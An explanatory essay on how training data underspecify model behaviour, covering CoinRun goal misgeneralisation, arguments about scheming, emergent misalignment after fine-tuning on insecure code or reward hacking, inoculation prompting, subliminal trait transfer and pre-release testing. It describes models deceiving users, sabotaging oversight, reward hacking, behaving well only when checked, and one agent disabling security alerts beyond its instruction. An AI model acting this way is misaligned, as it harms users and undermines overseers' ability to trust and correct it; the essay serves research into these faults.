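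In one experiment they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. In another they fine-tuned thirty copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The stress tests used damaged versions of the ordinary test photographs and a separate collection, ObjectNet, that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

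| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Scores varied more than twenty times as much across the copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On ObjectNet they varied only twice as much, so the amount of variation depends heavily on the test. A copy's score on ordinary images was little or no help in predicting its score on damaged ones.

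The fall in average accuracy is a familiar problem and can have causes other than underspecification. One image classifier for skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink predicts cancer in the training photographs, so any network that fits them well will probably use it, whatever the seed. With underspecification, only some seeds produce the fault, or some produce a milder form of it, and the ordinary score doesn't distinguish the resulting networks.

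D'Amour and colleagues found that the same training can produce different behaviour in medical systems too. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies showed nearly the same relation between predicted risk and actual disease on the four familiar types of camera, but clearly different relations on the fifth.

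In a language experiment, the researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights, five times with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each result twenty times. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all hundred models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences whose wording makes the answer clear, but where a model might rely on gender stereotypes about occupations instead. The correlation between a model's gender leanings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier work had found between different kinds of model. This correlation had almost no relation to accuracy. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so fine-tuning hadn't erased the effect of the pretraining seed.

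These results date from 2020, and the effects may be much larger or smaller in 2026 assistants. A bigger and more varied body of text should remove many coincidences like the one between birds and trees. But BiT had far more training data than ResNet-50, and its copies varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining room for improvement as models grow.

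Researchers can often find a path from one training run's weights to another's along which the training loss stays low, which is also some evidence that separate runs are more alike than their different weights suggest. But runs connected in this way can still behave differently in new situations. In the two-weight model, a straight line of perfect solutions runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the two ends give opposite answers about the bird over the sea.

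A company normally sells only one model, so its customers never see how models trained by the same recipe vary. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, not to the method that produced it. If the company retrains the model, even by the same recipe, it has to run the stress tests again.

### Measuring how much the data leave open

Changing the seed finds only some of the alternatives, because gradient descent may prefer one solution so strongly that every run lands on it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose a measure that would include the rest. They define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes,

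$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H}')}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H})}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ contains every model the architecture can represent. $\mathcal{H}'$ is the largest set of those models that all have low error on training and held-out data, but disagree with one another on nearly every input of a new kind. Taken literally, the last condition is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks they study, since at least two out of any three models must agree on each input. In practice they use something looser. They train several models at once on the same data and penalise them for responding to the same features of the input. The number of models that still manage to learn the task gives an idea of how much the data leave open, though they say this use of the method needs more validation.

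They tried it on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four always indicated the same label, so a model could use any of them. In each of four tests, only one picture still matched the label. Ordinary training produced a model that scored 99.8% when that picture was the handwritten digit and did no better than guessing when it was any of the others. The model had learned to use only a few pixels of the digit, the easiest feature. When they trained eight models with the penalty and then did some fine-tuning, the best model for each picture scored between 67% and 99.7%, close to what a model trained directly on that picture could do. So the data supported at least four different solutions, of which ordinary training had found only one.

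Teney and colleagues also worked with microscope images of possible tumours, where the aim is a model that works in hospitals that weren't in its training data. An ordinary classifier got 68.4% right in the new hospitals. The best classifier their method produced from the same underlying features got 82.5%. Fewer than a thousand labelled images from the new hospitals were enough to identify the best models, which accuracy in the familiar hospitals didn't reveal. Developers are therefore much better placed to choose a model if they can get a little data from the place where it will be used.

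### The coin at the end of the level

An image classifier that picks up the wrong feature makes mistakes, but a system that acts can competently pursue a goal its developer didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else is worth any. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, until it played well. In all of these levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles competently, but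 it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

The boat circled for points because its developers had rewarded the wrong thing. Here the developers correctly rewarded only getting the coin, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score on every training level, just as using the bird or the trees gave the same prediction.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. To test this, the researchers built levels in which it could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which suggests it had learned to go right. The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how many points the agent can expect from its current position. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference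 to them. One training run with one correct reward had produced two networks that had learned different things, and neither had learned that the coin earned the reward.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a loss of skill. Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is following a fixed rule that links what it observes to what it does. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible goals or rules. If the goal explanation is more probable but the reward is low, the goal has misgeneralised. In a simple grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a simulated agent heading efficiently for the wrong square had a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large, complex settings.

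Other games in the study went wrong in related ways:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, it went to the corner.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training levels didn't settle whether the task was about lines or about yellow things.
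- An agent earned points for opening chests, which needed keys, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it went on collecting them after it had enough.

The CoinRun fault was easy to fix. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and a higher percentage helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports correct behaviour from an agent that never received a reward for a moved coin, although it kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. All of these fixes give the agent experience of levels where the coin isn't at the far right end, so somebody must first notice that the coin is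 always there in the original levels.

Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several seeds. The training levels did not distinguish going right from going to the coin, but the learning method produced agents that went right each time, probably because going right is easier to learn. This resembles the two-weight model with its weights pulled towards zero, and the collages, where training settled on the handwritten digit. Getting the same behaviour from repeated training runs is therefore no sign that the behaviour is the intended one.

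### Can any amount of evidence settle it?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks the problem can't be solved. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he claims to have proved that nobody can know whether a language model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until the model misbehaves, and that safety testing can at best create the illusion that the problem has been solved.

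His proof depends on the fact that any finite record fits indefinitely many rules. If a model has behaved well in every test up to today, its record fits both "behave well" and "behave well until next Tuesday, then do harm", and there is another such rule for every later date. Language models are too complicated for anyone to see directly what they have learned, so researchers have to infer it from observations, and no set of observations will rule out every harmful rule.

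Arvan's argument is logically correct, but it applies equally to everything else. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue", which describes things that are examined before some future date and found to be green, and all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but we don't expect those examined after that date to be blue. Aspirin, bridges and trusted colleagues also have good records that are consistent with later failure. The argument works in reverse too. A model that has lied in every test fits the rule "lie until a certain date, then always be honest", but nobody would release it on that basis. Because the argument applies equally to the best-behaved and worst-behaved models, it gives us little help in deciding whether to trust either.

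The date-dependent rules are also harder to implement in a language model than they sound. The weights don't change after training, and computing with them doesn't track the date, so the model can turn harmful on Tuesday only if something in its input indicates that it is Tuesday. Many inputs do reveal the date, so such a model is possible, but the practical worry is which inputs change the model's behaviour.

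Part of the argument still holds. People trust bridges because they know a lot about steel, and they trust colleagues partly because they know a lot about people. That background knowledge makes the strange rules improbable. People know much less about language models, and CoinRun shows how wrong a natural guess about what an agent has learned can be. But research can narrow that gap. Even after Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, countless absurd rules still fitted all the training levels, but the agent mostly learned to go for the coin.

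### Counting the possible models

In a report on whether AIs might scheme, Joe Carlsmith discusses another argument, about what proportion of the possible models that score well in training would be schemers. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. A model needs fairly specific goals to score well without scheming, whereas a schemer could have a very wide range of long-term goals, since most of them would give it a reason to behave well while people are checking. On this argument, schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

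Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer such arguments with a parody about addition. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained a network on 992 of these addition problems. Among all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that get even half of the others right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

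Networks can fit the training data and still fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks scored almost perfectly on the training data but under 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Their weights were usually quite close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%. Ordinary training clearly doesn't choose evenly among all the networks that fit the training data.

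Besides, "more" depends on what one counts. The post *counting arguments in ai safety*, from May 2026, illustrates this with an old puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if it crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle. There is no right answer until one specifies how the chord is drawn. In the discussion, the post's author adds that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs. But evolution doesn't pick sequences evenly, and legs are common.

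Critics in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay revise the argument by counting settings of the weights instead of functions. A simple function leaves many weights free to take any value, so far more settings produce it than produce a complicated function. By this count, networks should learn to add, and the parody no longer works. But the revised argument implies that training favours simple solutions, and the simplest solution that fits the training data may not be the one the developer wanted.

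The experiments support the critics on this last point. A learning bias is useful to a developer only if it favours what the developer intended. In CoinRun the bias favoured going right, and in the collages it favoured a few pixels of a digit. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalising as humans want, or it wouldn't be economically useful. This is partly right, but developers also make their products useful by finding faults and adding data until the faults go away.

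The addition example also tests the network on more problems of the same kind. All fifty copies of ResNet-50 passed that kind of test with nearly the same score, but their scores diverged on pixelated images. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that models with better scores on familiar data also tend to do better on fairly different data. Both findings can be true, because a better model can do better on almost all data while models with equal scores on familiar data still differ on other data.

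The fix that worked in CoinRun might not work for scheming. Moving the coin exposed the wrong goal at once because the agent did nothing to hide it. A schemer would by definition give the right answer whenever it believed it was in training, so extra examples wouldn't distinguish it from an honest model. Belrose and Pope offer other reasons to think that training avoids schemers. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour in response to a subtle sign that nobody is checking. They also doubt that networks have a separate place for a goal, which training could fill with anything. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and the behaviour comes first. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

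These reasons do address how training works, which counting alone does not, but they are brief and hardly justify so low a figure. Treating goals as patterns of behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty either. Even if we don't say what the CoinRun agent "really" wanted, it is still a problem that it ran past the coin.

A chatbot's training contains coincidences of the same kind. When human raters score answers, a true answer and an answer that the raters believe is true earn the same reward whenever the raters are right. To separate the two, the developer needs examples in which the raters are wrong and someone knows it, which is much harder than moving a coin.

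## How training on one task changes behaviour on others

The CoinRun agent's mistake concerned the task it had trained on, but training a chatbot on one task can change its behaviour on seemingly unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when narrow training causes broad harmful behaviour that the training did not target. Developers routinely fine-tune models, and they check the behaviour they meant to change.

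### Insecure code

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues came across the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

Betley's team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. It did so, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some answers told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. Of the several models the team tried, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the effect most strongly, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

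Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code and gave an innocent reason, such as needing examples for a computer security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

The more informative control gave an innocent reason for requesting the vulnerable code. Its answers were the same as those in the original dataset, so the code alone can't explain the difference in behaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant needs no bad intentions to write vulnerable code for a teacher who asks for it, but probably has bad intentions if it slips the same code into a stranger's program.

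In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reran the controls on GPT-4.1, with seven seeds for each. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, a hundred times each, and used another language model to judge the answers. Models whose training requests gave an innocent reason produced almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble those requests, adding a line about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% on the reworded questions, so the result depends on the model. But in GPT-4.1, the innocent reason had partly hidden the misalignment, and the original questions were too unlike the training data to reveal it.

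### Diluting the bad data

No company would deliberately train a product on nothing but bad code. A more realistic worry is that some bad examples slip into a large, mostly good dataset. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models on the usual eight questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template. The rates of misaligned answers were:

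| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Usual questions | With the Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small share of good data made the models look safe on the usual questions, but it had much less effect when the prompt resembled code.

The topic of a prompt can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

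The two-weight model from the previous section gives a rough idea of why this happens. Let one weight, $b$, stand for a general tendency to do harm, and another, $w$, for an extra tendency that applies only to code. The total is $b + w$ on a coding prompt and $b$ on any other. If every training example is a coding prompt with a target total of 1, gradient descent starting from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), so the total on other prompts also rises to ½. If the data also include ordinary conversations with a target total of 0, the only solution is $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. Adding the harmless conversations therefore produces a model that is harmless in conversation but still fully harmful on anything that looks like code.

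Training on good data after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models already trained on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python template, the models then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, ten times the rate without it but still low. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used only 120 examples of secure code to reduce a misaligned GPT-4o's rate to 0.1% on their 44 test questions. A developer who knows about the problem can therefore repair most of it with little extra training. Detecting it is harder, because a model trained on mixed data would pass the usual test questions.

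### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A language model wrote the insecure code, so a model fine-tuned on it might have copied a bad character from the model that wrote it. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which provides no written answers to copy. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or incorrect answers about health, law or car maintenance. Broad misalignment appeared again and grew as training went on. The grader gave only one number per attempt, which is too little information to describe a bad character, so the researchers suspect that the model already had a representation of one that training could draw on.

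In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem using environments from the company's real training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing the job. The researchers found that a model that learned to cheat this way became misaligned more broadly. When they then trained it on human feedback, the misalignment survived in some contexts but not others, much as it did in the models trained on mixed data.

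Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models showed 0% misalignment on the main test questions, but they deceived users more, made up more facts and were more inclined to sabotage human oversight. The two experiments used different models and training, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Either way, developers can't assume that learning to cheat on code will affect only how a model codes.

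### Asking for the bad behaviour

The control that gave an innocent reason for the act suggests a remedy. If a model generalises from what an act implies about the assistant, the developer can change that implication without changing the act. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a system prompt to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removing the prompt when they use the model.

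In the simplest example, a model learns from mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally it picks up both habits. When the training prompts say that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model still responds in English after training, but it often uses capitals.

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from scores called logits, one for each token. When a token with probability $p$ appears in the training text, training pushes its logit up in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the training responses are in Spanish and written in capitals. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.001 after an ordinary English prompt, $1-p$ is 0.999. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, $1-p$ falls to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, but it still learns to write in capitals because the instruction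 doesn't make them more likely. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour across all prompts.

The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets when the training prompts told the model, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". One dataset was the insecure code and another showed reward hacking. The third contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on it had also made models broadly misaligned. A placebo prompt that described a coding assistant without mentioning errors didn't help, so the content of the instruction matters.

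MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning. Their prompts presented reward hacking as acceptable, which substantially reduced the spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer can change how a model generalises without changing which acts it rewards. Anthropic has since used the technique in training its products.

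Inoculation doesn't remove what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues could still bring out the misalignment by telling the model that it writes insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could also bring it out, including one that called the model a truth-seeking AI. Misalignment rates were especially high when a prompt told the model to tell it like it is, not fear offending the politically correct, and reflect the tone of the post. xAI blamed nearly the same lines for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The prompt had no such effect on GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning, or on copies trained on secure code, so the harm came from the prompt and the altered weights together.

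In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included ninety answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same format as the training data. They then inoculated ten copies by training them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of these copies nearly always claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was present and almost never did without it. The copies also claimed to be Hitler fairly often when instructed *never* to adopt an unexpected character. With a prompt about being funny when roleplaying, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in their random seeds. A differently worded inoculation gave far better results, so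 these figures don't describe inoculation in general.

Anthropic's training differs from most of these experiments because the model learns from its own attempts, including its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. It is still unclear how much hidden misalignment inoculation leaves in a commercial model.

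### Traits that pass through numbers

So far, someone reading the training data could have noticed the flawed code or the strange tastes. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) showed that this isn't always possible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out their method:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats.
2. Have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
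3. Fine-tune a "student" model on those responses.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

The student model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data contained nothing about cats. This effect, called subliminal learning, is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

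A short calculation suggests why a common starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes that links small changes in the weights to changes in the output. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by $\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta$, and

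$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its $J$ differs and this is no longer guaranteed.

In the cat example, the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt, so its weights don't change. But Blank and colleagues found that such a prompt has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes this work and a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that most of the transfer depends on a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Removing those positions from training mostly stops the transfer.

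It is harder to predict which traits the student will pick up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to express both the teacher's traits and related ones. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher works almost like a random network when it produces the numbers, so prompts about lions and tigers may leave different traces. That would help explain why preferences for some animals transfer much better than others. Researchers also dispute how widely the effect occurs, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

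Developers often train new models on text generated by older ones. If both come from the same base model, the new model may pick up a trait from the older one even if developers read or filter the text for bad content. Generating the text with a model from an unrelated family should lower this risk.

### Why would a narrow change spread?

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by personas, the consistent characters that a model learned to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million components. They picked out the thousand components that had become most active after training on bad advice, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. The component with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o give villainous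 answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. On this account, a model is more likely to give bad advice when it imitates a villain, so training on bad advice reinforces the villain persona, including its other harmful behaviour.

This experiment changed the component directly, so it is better evidence than a correlation. After o3-mini was trained on bad answers, its written reasoning also sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, so the effect is probably not just the loss of earlier safety training.

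Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) propose that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. To misbehave only on medical questions, a model has to learn both the misbehaviour and when to use it. In the two-weight model, suppose a change in $b$ has three times the effect of the same change in $w$, so the total on a coding prompt is $3b + w$. If gradient descent starts from zero, 90% of the total then comes from the general tendency. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

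In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with many different step-size schedules, hoping that one would lead to a narrower solution, but none did. When they used more than 200 test questions, no run had both a lower training loss than another and a safety score more than about five points higher out of 100. This result covers only one model and one dataset, but it is consistent with the idea that training tends towards the broad change.

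Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that both the surprise and the talk of evil personas are overdone. In their view, a model generalises more strongly to prompts that resemble its training data, as one would expect of any trained model. They measured resemblance inside the model before the harmful fine-tuning, as

$$d = 1 - \cos(a, \mu)$$

where $a$ is the model's internal activity on a test prompt and $\mu$ its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts with a smaller $d$ drew more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Before the fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

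Li and colleagues also found that rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Models that they had simply instructed to be evil were often worse overall than the fine-tuned models, but their harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance. When the researchers took the "misalignment direction" they had found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

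These results count against a single evil switch that works the same way in every model. They are weaker evidence against a persona that some prompts evoke more than others, because such a persona could produce the same pattern of distances. The three explanations may describe one process, in which training strengthens an existing character because that is the easiest change, and the character appears most readily in contexts similar to those in training. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods, so nobody has properly tested the explanations against one another.

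### What the usual rate leaves out

Most of these studies boil misalignment down to one number, the share of bad answers to a small set of questions. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures eight behaviours separately, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items. They leave out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, and train most models' counterparts on the same prompts with good answers. If a behaviour occurs at a rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the benchmark records

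$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model has used up. A rise in deception from 60% to 77%, for example, gives 0.425.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. Betley's eight questions gave a good idea of how much behaviour changed overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but not of which behaviours changed. When two models had identical rates on those questions, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. On average, the eight models trained on insecure code scored zero on the questions that made that dataset well known, but their discrimination rose by 0.18, which a developer relying on those questions would have missed.

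The average change also varied widely between models. It was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and size didn't explain the difference. Some of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their LoRA fine-tuning left much of the Qwen model's unusual architecture untouched. If so, its score would be low mainly because the fine-tuning barely altered the model, rather than because the model is safe. They trained each combination with only one seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

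### Can developers predict it?

Li and colleagues' distance is the most promising measure so far, because a developer can calculate it before fine-tuning. But the correlations they report come from the layer of the network that gave the best result, which they could identify only afterwards, although many other layers gave similar results. For the datasets of bad advice, the nearest prompts were also the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts may leave more room for a harmful answer. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could also change how harmful the answers were, and distance barely predicted these changes. A more elaborate measure did better, but the researchers had to fit it to the answers of models they had already fine-tuned.

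Zhang and colleagues' method also can't tell a developer in advance whether a new dataset will do harm, because it needs scores from the fine-tuned model. They used a model's internal activity on each test question, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how safe its answers would be afterwards. On held-out questions, this explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. The method could save a developer some testing, since the fine-tuned model only has to be scored on the other questions. The same team found that training on even the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions on a public forum made models somewhat misaligned, which few people would have guessed from reading the answers.

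Inoculation prompting comes closer to something a developer can plan. A separate work also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it works as an inoculation. A developer can therefore compare many instructions without a training run for each, then train with the best. This is harder for emergent misalignment, since *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused. Small changes in wording also matter, as Tan and colleagues got better results from prompts that mentioned malice than from those that mentioned only evil.

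Researchers are better at predicting where a known effect will appear than whether a given training run will produce one. They found every main effect described here either by surprise or in an experiment designed to look for it, and explained it afterwards. Developers can at least detect a known effect sooner. Wang and colleagues saw their villain component become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment questions. They knew which component to watch because they had already studied models that had gone wrong in the same way.

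## What behavioural tests can show before release

Developers often can't predict what a training run will do to a model, so they have to test the result. Behavioural testing means giving the model some input and judging only what it says and does. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI accepts that nobody can try a model in every possible situation, so it relies on fixed sets of test cases, replays of real conversations, and AI agents that search for failures. These methods differ mainly in where the inputs come from, which largely determines how much developers can learn from a good result.

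### Fixed test sets

When OpenAI finds that a model fails in some way, it often builds a set of tasks that could provoke the same failure, with criteria for judging the response. It then gives the same tasks to later models. Some tasks check whether an agent gets round an explicit denial of permission. Others check whether it hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing a job, exposes sensitive data, or carries out another agent's unauthorised requests. OpenAI can compare models by their failure rates on each set.

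Fixed sets of test questions are good at detecting old faults that return, but they miss faults nobody has thought of. For example, a developer who asked only the usual eight questions would have approved the GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code diluted with other data, because those models misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled code.

A failure rate also depends on what the developer counts as failure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. Many such tests count refusals. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the journalist Caroline Ryan reports Anthropic's objection that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, and so fail to direct a person in crisis towards help.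 Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. It warns that results can change when test designers turn an open question into a multiple-choice one, or even just reorder the options.

### Replaying real conversations

Users put models in situations that test designers would not think of. OpenAI found that one of its agents had disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts too.

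A developer can use such situations by replaying past conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
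4. Use other language models to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds.

Simulating deployment produces an expected rate for each kind of misbehaviour, such as 5 in every 100,000 replies. After release, the developer can measure the actual rate in real traffic and compare it with the forecast. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had started using the method alongside its other checks.

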